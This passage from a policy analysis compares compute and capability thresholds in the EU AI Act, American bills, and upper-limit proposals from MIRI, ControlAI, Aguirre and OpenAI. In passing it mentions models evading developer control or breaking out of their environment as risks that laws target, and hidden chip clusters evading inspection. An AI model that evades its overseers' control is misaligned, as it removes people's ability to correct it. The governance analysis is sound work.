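### Can a dangerous model leave the upper tier?

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP at a time when the largest runs use 50 times as much. Many rival models beat it on every general benchmark, but with its safety filters removed, it can guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

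A company whose model is above the threshold must notify the Commission and take on the upper-tier duties. Article 52 lets the company argue that "exceptionally" the model does not present systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics", but the duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The burden of proof is on the company, which must manifestly call into question the presumption that the model presents systemic risks.

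The company's obvious argument is that its model is mediocre. Under the guidelines, a company can show that its model presents no systemic risk by showing that it lacks high-impact capabilities, because Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. By that definition, a model that isn't among the most advanced can't present systemic risk. The company would submit the model's benchmark scores and details of its size, design and data. The Commission would also consider how far the training compute exceeds the threshold, which in this case is only slightly. On this reading, the Commission wouldn't consider the biological danger, and the rebuttal would probably succeed.

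The Commission would have some grounds for refusing. Article 3(64) refers to capabilities in the plural and doesn't clearly require a model to match the leaders at everything. If the best models can also guide a novice, the Commission could find that this one matches them in the respect that matters. But its own guidelines equate having high-impact capabilities with being "amongst the 'most advanced models'", which suggests an overall ranking. The word "exceptionally" also supports refusal, since it implies that successful rebuttals should be rare. If most models above 10^25 FLOP are far behind the frontier, accepting that as grounds for rebuttal would make successful rebuttals common.

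The company would have a weaker case if it relied on its safety filters. The Commission does not accept mitigations as a reason to take a model out of the tier, because the underlying risk remains and the company still has to manage it. Under the guidelines, a dangerous frontier model therefore stays in the tier even if it has good safeguards, while a dangerous model that is merely out of date may be able to leave.

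The timing of notification widens this gap, because the Commission could accept a company's rebuttal before anyone has tested the model for biological hazards. A company may have to notify the Commission before training and can support its rebuttal with forecast benchmark scores. It must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. But it could argue that the Commission relied on the model's general ability compared with its rivals, which a newly discovered hazard doesn't change.

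The Commission could still return the model to the systemic-risk tier by designating it, which the guidelines expressly allow after a successful rebuttal. It would have to find that the model has an "impact equivalent" to that of the most advanced models. Such a finding is plausible because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to public health and security. But none of the factors listed in Recital 111 is a dangerous capability, and Article 3(65) still ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. A company that had just won its rebuttal would therefore have a reasonable case for challenging the designation in court.

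The rules could also treat equally dangerous models differently. The Commission judges whether a model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, and Article 52 provides for later reassessment only of models the Commission has designated. A company that notified when its model was near the frontier therefore has no clear way out of the tier once other models overtake it, while a rival that trained an equally capable model two years later could rebut the presumption at once.

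In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another external study for the Commission's research service, Vanschoren (2025) warns that a model could score below the frontier on general benchmarks and still help with cyberattacks or nuclear attacks. Vanschoren proposes two triggers for the upper tier, one for high general capability and another for harmful tendencies that safety tests reveal. To limit the cost, every general-purpose model would first go through a cheap screen, and only models above a minimum capability or intended for high-risk fields would undergo the expensive tests.

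A second trigger of this kind would add something close to a hazard floor, though its reliability would depend on the tests. Vanschoren describes cybersecurity testing as quite mature but says tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. The initial screen would also need a low threshold for flagging models, or it would miss the mediocre but dangerous ones that the second trigger is meant to catch.

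### Is the lower tier a hazard floor?

The Act's lower tier does not work as a hazard floor, which would need a trigger based on danger and duties that reduce it. The tier covers models because they are versatile, so it includes both a harmless chatbot and one that can help someone make a biological weapon. It does not require the developer of either model to test for weapons knowledge, restrict access or protect the model from theft. The required copyright policy and summary of training content serve authors and publishers, and much of the required documentation is for companies that build products on the model.

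The lower tier's documentation has some value for safety as a source of information about possible hazards. The Commission's AI Office can request it and might use it to decide whether to designate a model. But the open-source exemption removes the documentation duty for many of the models that anyone can download and modify, which are the hardest to control after release.

Some hazardous models fall outside both tiers. The guidelines exclude models that can perform only a narrow set of tasks, giving chess and weather prediction as examples. A specialised model for designing proteins or viruses would probably be excluded for the same reason, however dangerous it was. The revoked American order addressed this with a separate, lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

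The EU has since added a rule much closer to a hazard floor elsewhere in the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments adopted in July, bans certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose, as well as any system that can foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material without significant modification if the provider hasn't put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. It has applied since 2 December 2026, regardless of a system's training compute or distance from the frontier.

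A similar rule could cover practical help with biological weapons, but it would be harder to enforce, because judging whether a model's laboratory advice would help a novice takes specialists and careful trials, while an official can see whether an app has produced an illegal image. Still, the ban shows that European legislators can define a floor by what a system does and what safeguards it lacks.

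### Whether to move the 10^25 line

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art". It would do this by delegated act, which needs no new legislation, although the European Parliament or the Council can block it. Recital 111 describes 10^25 as an "initial" threshold that "should be adjusted over time" for developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware.

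Neither text states whether the number should rise or fall. The answer depends on the threshold's purpose, and the relative definition in Article 3(64) is a reason to raise it. If every developer adopts the same improved methods, their models all improve but their ranking stays much the same, so a threshold meant to identify the leading models should rise with the compute used in the largest training runs. It should fall only if some developers can match the leaders with far less compute.

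Erben and colleagues think legislators probably meant the original figure to capture models as capable as the best ones at the time. Negotiators reached agreement in December 2023. If the largest training runs have kept growing four- to fivefold a year since then, three years of growth have made them 64 to 125 times larger. A threshold that started at the frontier and kept pace with it would now be near 10^27 FLOP.

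In 2025 the same study advised raising the threshold to 10^26 because 10^25 captured older models that probably posed no systemic risk, and keeping it there would stretch the regulator's staff. It suggested aiming for the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing the threshold twice a year. Each review would have to allow for training runs roughly doubling in size before the next one. Because a large run takes two to six months, the regulator could also publish a range of likely future thresholds to help companies plan. For the longer term, the study leaned towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body instead of a formula tied to the largest run.

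Erben and colleagues also considered what should happen when models that need less compute gain dangerous capabilities. They would rely first on "alternative regulatory mechanisms" and lower the compute threshold only as a last resort, because lowering it would bring in many older models. This approach makes sense if another mechanism is ready, but the Act offers little besides designation for models below the threshold.

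Political pressure has also favored a higher threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, a report for the news service MLex, wrote that France and Germany wanted one to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. Since Article 52 already allows rebuttal, they presumably wanted a procedure that was easier for companies to use. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

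In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not promised to update the threshold, despite requests from experts and governments, and that tens of models were likely to cross it in the coming months.

If the threshold rose to 10^26 FLOP, models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would drop into the lower tier unless the Commission designated them, and their developers would no longer have to test for dangers or guard against theft. This would matter less in a true hybrid, because a hazard floor would still cover any of those models known to be dangerous. Without that floor, the existing threshold partly substitutes for it by accident, keeping models in the upper tier after they fall behind the frontier. It is a poor substitute, because companies with harmless models bear duties they don't need,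 and a company with a dangerous one may be able to rebut the presumption.

Making the presumption of systemic risk easier to rebut would help individual companies, but it would not exempt a whole class of models at once. Each company would still have to prepare evidence, and its duties would apply until the Commission decided. Under the current guidelines, rebuttal depends mostly on whether a model lags behind the leading ones. If the Commission also considered whether the model had a known dangerous capability, rebuttal could separate harmless older models from hazardous ones.

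The Brussels research centre CERRE (2025) criticises the Act more broadly for relying on a single quantity, compute, which it regards as a significant departure from technological neutrality. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would not address this criticism. The Act began as a law about AI systems and the contexts in which people use them, and legislators added the compute thresholds after models such as those behind ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations.

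### The position in December 2026

The threshold has not changed. The Commission's online text of Article 51, consolidated to 27 July 2026 and still on its website in late November, sets it at 10^25 and keeps the instruction to amend it when necessary.

The 2026 amendments also left the upper tier unchanged. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official text, contains no changes to Article 3(64), Articles 51 to 55 or Annex XIII. Legislators postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but not those for general-purpose models. They also restated the Commission's power to change the threshold by delegated act. That power runs until August 2029 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Under a revised Article 56, the Commission must assess whether codes of practice cover the duties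 in Articles 53 and 55, taking the utmost account of the opinion of a board of member states.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published a list or announced any designations yet. It would need to use its designation power to classify a dangerous model as having systemic risk if the provider had rebutted the presumption or the model had never reached 10^25 FLOP.

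The Commission has been able to enforce both tiers' duties, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a Sorbonne University page that reproduces the Commission's summary, adds that providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

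## Multi-tier proposals and upper limits from policy groups and laboratories

Policy groups and AI companies have proposed schemes that go further than the EU AI Act. Some require permits for dangerous models, and others add an upper limit on compute or capability that nobody may exceed without special permission. An American model bill from 2024 comes close to a full hybrid of fixed and frontier-indexed tiers in a single definition. The upper-limit schemes aim instead to keep AI below a certain level altogether, which changes the direction in which their compute thresholds should move.

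### The Center for AI Policy's four levels of concern

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a draft bill for Congress called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It would create a federal agency to regulate AI systems at four levels of concern. The definitions and duties below come from *RTFB*, a section-by-section review of the bill by the AI blogger Mowshowitz.

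| Level | Definition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No capability likely to pose a major security risk; initially, under 10^24 FLOP in the final training run | None |
| Medium | A small chance of acquiring such a capability; initially, at least 10^24 FLOP | Register the training plan and test the system every month |
| High | At least one capability that could pose a major security risk, *or* capabilities at or very near the frontier | Get separate permits for hardware, training, holding the weights and deployment |
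| Extremely high | For the agency to define within 12 months | For the agency to set within 30 months |

The bill classes a model as high-concern if it meets either a hazard floor or a frontier-indexed test. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon stays at this level however many newer models surpass it. A frontier model is also included even if nobody has found anything dangerous in it, because the bill treats its threats as not yet fully understood. Once newer models overtake it, it no longer qualifies on that basis. The bill differs from the hybrid described earlier mainly in requiring the same four permits whether the danger is known or unknown.

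At the medium level, compute determines which systems need testing, and test results trigger the more demanding duties, much as Heim and Koessler recommend. A company planning a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, for example, would register its maximum compute, the system's purpose and the training location. It would then test the system monthly against benchmarks the agency chose. If the system scored 80% on any of them, the company would have to stop training and report the result, and the system would become high-concern.

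Like any constant compute line, the filter would miss more dangerous models as algorithms improved, unless the agency lowered it.

The agency could do so, and the bill favours stricter rules. By 1 September each year, the agency's head must review the high-concern thresholds and correct any that are inadequate. Mowshowitz points out that the review should also cover whether each threshold is still necessary. Under the bill, a court could set aside a rule that tightened a definition only on clear and convincing evidence that setting it aside would pose no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority.

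### Objections to the model bill

Mowshowitz supports most of the bill's core ideas, including permits for dangerous systems and monitoring of AI hardware, but thinks the medium level starts too low, at 10^24 FLOP, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold.

A larger objection concerns the discretion given to panels of three randomly chosen judges, who would score each permit application on criteria such as the company's security plan, its reputation and its record of forecasting what its models can do. A company could spend heavily on preparation without knowing what score it needed, and officials could use the process to favour insiders or punish companies they disliked. Mowshowitz would make more of the criteria firm requirements, but he accepts that some discretion has to remain because a purely mechanical rule invites evasion.

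The bill's exemptions depend on what a system is used for. Developers of self-driving cars, weather forecasts, fraud detection and image generators could apply for one with a form of less than two pages. Mowshowitz argues that eligibility for this fast track should depend on a system's underlying capabilities, because a company might train a powerful general model and declare a narrow purpose for it. Jules Robins, another reader he quotes, saw a related loophole in that predicting supply and demand well might require a model that can forecast much of what happens in the world.

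Mowshowitz thinks the bill is too vague about open-weight models. It directs officials to weigh the benefits of open development fairly, yet its deployment criteria include tracing users, preventing later changes that raise risk, and being able to shut the system down. A developer that has published a model's weights can do none of these. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute objected instead that the bill would force open-source projects to track their users. Green-Lowe replied for the Center for AI Policy in *letter to the editor of reason magazine* that open-source projects would be exempt from application fees and that regulators would have to apply the safety rules fairly. Neither point explains how an open-weight developer could meet the criteria.

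Chilson and Mowshowitz agreed about one clause in the bill on changing thresholds. Under American law, an agency may not reissue a rule in substantially the same form after Congress has rejected it. The bill would treat a rule as different if any material threshold or consequence changed by at least 20%. If Congress rejected a rule with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the agency could reissue it at 1.2 × 10^24. That change is trivial on a scale measured in factors of ten, and Mowshowitz would delete the clause.

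The extremely-high-concern level is an upper limit, but the bill sets no number for it and leaves its definition to the agency. The agency would have to consider whether developers had mathematical proof that a system was robustly aligned, meaning that it would reliably act as intended, and whether the system was inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz expects no system at this level to pass, which would amount to a ban for the foreseeable future. How much the ban would restrict developers depends almost entirely on how the agency defines the level.

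The bill had no congressional sponsors when it appeared, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a forum post. A year later the Center for AI Policy (2025) replaced it with a narrower draft that exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training. Independent auditors would check the remaining developers' safeguards before a federal office issued deployment permits. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, $1 billion would pay for a single final training run of about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, about 1,400 times the compute threshold for the first bill's medium level.

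### Schemes with an upper limit

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants to prevent anyone from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), proposes caps of 10^27 FLOP on training and 10^20 FLOP per second on running a model. The second cap is about the combined top speed of 100,000 of the chips Meta used for Llama 3.1. It would cover inference compute, which Ansari found missing from existing rules.

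Below the caps, Aguirre's tiers depend on how many of the three properties a system has. A system strong in only one, such as an excellent but narrow protein designer, would face rules suited to its use. For a system with two, the developer would register it before training, then submit a safety case and pass independent audits before release. A system with all three would need an approved safety plan before training, along with guarantees that people could control it and shut it down. Systems above either compute cap would remain illegal until countries jointly agreed to lift that cap. The property-based tiers are fixed, like a hazard floor, because a system doesn't become less autonomous when a better one appears. But they measure general power, so a narrow model with a dangerous biological skill could fall into a lighter tier.

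In 2024 the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) for 20 years. It combines compute limits and licences with direct bans on certain behaviours and abilities, such as improving other AI or being able to break out of the environment where developers run the system. Regulators would lower the compute limits as algorithms improved. The bans on particular abilities would apply regardless of how much compute a developer used. The group now campaigns for a straightforward prohibition, according to its *Superintelligent AI*.

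The strictest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval, and officials can monitor and pause them, while smaller runs need no permission.

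Some models of late 2025 were already above the upper line of 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 had used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a training run at the line costs about $1 million. MIRI set the line this low as a precaution, because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence or a model that could automate AI research. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake hard. MIRI describes the limit as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP, with the methods available when the treaty starts, will not be enough to train such a system.

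The treaty would allow exceptions for activities such as safety testing, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. People could also keep using older models that exceeded the limit and give them up to 10^23 FLOP of further training. An existing model that could help a novice make a weapon would therefore remain in use unless another law restricted it, while a new, harmless model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. This is a poor result for a hazard floor, but it follows from the treaty's purpose of stopping the advance towards superintelligence.

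To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate AI chips and forbid clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need 730 days to perform 10^24 operations. A group that hid 160 of them could do it in 73 days. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find clusters as small as 16 chips.

### Why some compute lines fall and others rise

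An upper limit is meant to block a level of capability, so its compute threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and thinks recent progress has been much faster. Even at the slower rate, a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to 1.1 × 10^23 after two years and 1.2 × 10^22 after four. By MIRI's estimate, a run at the four-year threshold would cost about $12,000, and cheaper chips would reduce the price further. If the threshold keeps falling, the ban eventually covers runs that students and small firms can afford, and it becomes impossible to enforce.

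Scher and colleagues try to avoid this by restricting research as well as compute. Their treaty would ban work on algorithms that advances AI towards superintelligence, and officials would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Developers running monitored training would have to use algorithms from before the treaty. In the earlier worked example, the aim is to hold both *a*, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, and *f*, the growth of the largest run, at one, so that the gap never opens. If this worked, the compute limit could stay where it was. However, it would require control over what scientists may study, which is far more intrusive than counting operations, and a secret improvement in algorithms would still weaken the limit.

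Schemes concerned with cost hold constant either the number of developers they cover or the amount a developer can spend before the rules apply. Erben and colleagues advised raising the European threshold to keep the number of covered models small. The $1 billion exemption in the 2025 American draft allows more compute each year without being amended, because the same money buys more operations.

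Recent models also suggest that compute thresholds can become too high to catch even frontier models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report by 机器之心, describes a December 2026 disclosure by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often far less. Aguirre's training cap of 10^27 FLOP would not have stopped their development, because each used less than a tenth of that compute.

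### OpenAI's evolving limits and Anthropic's reply

OpenAI has proposed upper limits based on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, rather than on compute. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, published the proposal on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want these limits even for AI with the right goals, because something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Before passing each limit, a laboratory would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

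The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. Testers give the model text it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigned to each word fragment that actually came next. The average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities is called the loss, and, with natural logarithms:

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Lower loss indicates a more capable model, so a limit on capability becomes a minimum permitted loss. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when its models began to solve open problems in mathematics, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Perplexity therefore fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1.

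Perplexity has an advantage over compute for a moving tier, because regulators wouldn't have to keep lowering the limit as pre-training becomes more efficient. A developer that finds a more efficient method reaches a lower perplexity with the same compute, and so reaches the limit sooner. A commenter from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made a similar point in a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), calling the measure much better in direction than compute alone.

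A tier defined by loss misses whatever a model gains after pre-training. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss figures with a reply. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The difference comes from later training, especially reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's own data similarly. Pre-training scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a tier defined by loss would have treated the two models as nearly equal, although the newer one was much better.

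A limit on loss alone could also lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan (2026) warns in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* "may be a more dangerous path". This is a strong objection to a limit that uses only loss, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested something broader. Kaplan describes his proposal as one in which laboratories would adopt common limits "based on loss and other measurements". Those limits would have to rely heavily on the other measurements, which would bring back the difficulties of capability testing.

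Comparing models from different companies is even harder because each laboratory measures loss on its own private text. OpenAI uses internal code, for example, so a loss of 0.76 there may not mean the same as 0.76 at another company. Each company could still limit its models relative to its own earlier ones. But a legal tier for every model close to the world's best would need a common test, held by someone other than the developers. Even then, a company whose training data resembled the test would look more advanced than it was.

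Loss also doesn't measure how far a model exceeds human ability, which is what OpenAI wants to limit. People would have to decide separately what degree of superiority a loss of 0.76, for example, corresponded to. New capabilities have appeared at losses that nobody predicted, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked in response to OpenAI's figures.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI named no first limit, inspector or penalty. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the essay, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The criticism is fair as long as laboratories can decide for themselves when their safeguards are good enough. It would be much weaker if they fixed the required safeguards in advance and let outsiders check them. Kaplan raised the possibility of placing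 independent evaluators inside laboratories. Respondents to a 2024 survey of 166 experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025).

### What is fixed and what moves in each proposal

| Proposal | What is fixed | What moves | Direction | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model bill of 2024 | The definition of a dangerous capability | The frontier trigger; the compute and benchmark lines | The frontier trigger rises with the best models; reviews favour stricter lines | A new federal agency, with review by Congress and the courts |
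| Model bill of 2025 | The $1 billion exemption | The compute that this sum buys | Up | Congress |
| *Keep the Future Human* | The tests of autonomy, generality and intelligence | The compute caps | Up only by international agreement | National authorities for the tiers; countries jointly for the caps |
| *A Narrow Path* | The ban on superintelligence and on certain abilities | The compute limits | Down as algorithms improve | National and international regulators |
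| MIRI's draft treaty | The aim of preventing superintelligence; the permitted algorithms | The 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP lines | Either way; down if algorithms improve despite the research ban | A council led by the United States and China |
| OpenAI's proposal | The requirement to show safeguards before passing a limit | The permitted capability relative to people | Up as safety methods and human abilities improve | Laboratories by agreement, with no inspector named |

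## American laws and bills that add tiers by developer size

American legislators have mostly based their tiers on developer size. A typical law sets one compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the figure from the 2023 executive order, and calls any company that has trained a model above it a "frontier developer". Every frontier developer has some light duties, and those with high revenue or large AI budgets have heavier ones. A company's place in the upper tiers doesn't depend on what its models can do or how they compare with the best, so these laws have neither a fixed capability floor nor a frontier-indexed top tier. Their definition of catastrophic risk could serve as a floor, but it applies only above the compute threshold.

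### The state laws

Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment observed that state legislators had turned from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over the earlier bill. Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. A "large" frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

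Two companies could each train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP that can help a novice make a biological weapon. If one company earns $600 million a year and the other $300 million, only the first needs a framework. A third company that earns $10 billion might reach the same capability with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and it would have no duties under either tier if it has never trained a larger model.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, covered models whose training both took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million in computing. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own computing cost exceeded $5 million. Amendments in March 2026 removed the cost test and the coverage of distilled models, which brought the law close to California's.

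Dropping the cost test made the law stricter. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the real threshold was already above 10^26 and would have risen as computing got cheaper. But the law became weaker when it dropped distilled models. The 2025 version would have covered a student model distilled from a frontier model using 2 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of about $14 million. The amended version doesn't cover that model, even if it has learned the teacher's most dangerous skills.

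Illinois has a related law, SB 315. The main federal bill's sponsors group it with SB 53 and RAISE. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares state and international rules, reports signs of a consensus forming around published safety frameworks.

### The case for sorting developers by size

Supporters argue that heavy duties should fall on the companies that can bear them. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the federal bill, said "Not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Much of the cost of an audit or a safety framework is the same whatever the company earns. For example, compliance costing $5 million a year would take 1% of revenue at a company on California's $500 million threshold, but 25% at a start-up earning $20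 million.

Size is also easy to check, because accountants already record revenue and spending. A company can't shrink its revenue by splitting a training run in two, and a law that counts affiliates together makes it hard for a large developer to pass as a small one by using a subsidiary. Some people would go further and regulate companies instead of models.

However, a company's revenue is a poor guide to the danger of its models. A laboratory with wealthy investors and no product could spend $5 billion on training and still have too little revenue for California's upper tier, even though it could afford a safety framework as easily as many companies that must have one. A revenue test therefore fails by its sponsors' own standard when investors rather than customers fund a developer.

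### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill tries to correct this by counting spending as well. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released in June 2026. ArcaMax reported that the draft defined a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, even the draft's lowest tier required revenue above $50 million, whereas the state laws have no revenue test at that level. A laboratory without customers would therefore have had no duties under the draft, even if it had trained the world's most powerful model.

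Seven weeks after releasing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its section on frontier models as a separate bill, a pace that *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an approving forum post, calls fast for Congress on any subject. Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as a "risk-based framework". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no revenue test for the lowest tier and combines revenue with AI spending for the other two:

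| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for an annual audit; register with the government; report regularly on risks from internal use |
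| Very large frontier developer | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Retain a licensed verifier for ongoing assessment |

Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it. Companies recalculate the 36-month totals every month and include their affiliates in them. A laboratory with $100 million in annual revenue and $1 billion in annual AI spending would count as large under the bill, but not under the June draft.

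A developer must pass both the spending and revenue tests to enter a higher tier, so high spending alone is not enough. A laboratory that spent $12 billion over three years and earned $4 billion would stay in the middle tier, and one that spent the same amount but earned only $40 million would stay in the bottom tier. Requiring only one of the tests would close this gap, but it would also move companies with small AI programmes and high revenue from other businesses into higher tiers.

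### What each tier would have to do

A developer in the lowest tier must publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. The report must include details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must also describe any catastrophic risk assessments made under the developer's safety framework. But the bill requires only large developers to have a framework, and it doesn't require smaller developers to assess catastrophic risk at all, so a smaller developer could apparently comply with a report that contains nothing about catastrophic risk.

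The lowest tier's duties include reporting incidents. A frontier developer must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, such as the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must alert law enforcement within 24 hours.

A large developer's framework must explain the company's risk thresholds, how it decides whether a model has crossed them, and how it decides whether to release the model or use it internally. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for these frameworks. Within those requirements, each company chooses its own thresholds, much as companies do under the EU's Code of Practice. The annual auditor then checks whether the company has followed its framework, so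 a company with a weak framework could still pass.

Only the top tier has an outsider judge whether the framework is good enough. A very large developer must retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the Under Secretary licenses. The IVO has access to unredacted records, and it reports at least every six months on the developer's framework, governance and safeguards. It also examines models that the developer uses internally and hasn't released. An IVO can lose its licence if the models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to correct it adequately.

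An IVO considers protection adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is less firm than a hazard floor. If two models gave a novice the same help with a weapon, an IVO could approve the safeguards on only one of them because that model was also expected to speed up drug discovery.

One power in the bill applies to frontier developers of every size. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding of danger. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. The power is triggered by danger regardless of company size, as a hazard floor requires, but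 it covers only models above 10^26 FLOP.

### A fixed standard of harm above a compute threshold

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

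- helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, in a way that isn't publicly available
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

This standard is fixed rather than tied to the best models of the day, and the official who can raise the bill's other thresholds cannot change the 50 casualties or the $1 billion.

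The definition excludes information that people can easily find elsewhere, but only if they can find it in "a source other than a foundation model" (a general model of the kind the bill regulates). A developer therefore couldn't use this exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions. Without that wording, the standard might have weakened over time, because once one open-weight model offered a dangerous recipe, developers of later models might have been able to use the exclusion for the same recipe.

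The single-incident rule narrows the definition. If a model helped 20 poisoners who each killed three people, 60 people would die, but no single incident would reach the threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the June draft lacked this rule, which the state laws contain and the FRONTIER Act adopts.

A more serious weakness is that the standard applies only to models above 10^26 FLOP. Safety frameworks, incident reports, IVO assessments and emergency orders all concern frontier models, which the bill defines by compute alone. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP could create a clear risk of thousands of deaths without triggering any of these requirements. This is true even if the developer is in the top tier, because its smaller models still don't count as frontier models.

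The bill would come much closer to a hybrid if it also imposed duties on the developer of any general model once the developer had good reason to believe the model met the definition of catastrophic risk. Someone would still have to decide which smaller models to test, and Congress would need to turn a standard about possible harm into capabilities testers can measure.

### Thresholds that the regulator can only increase

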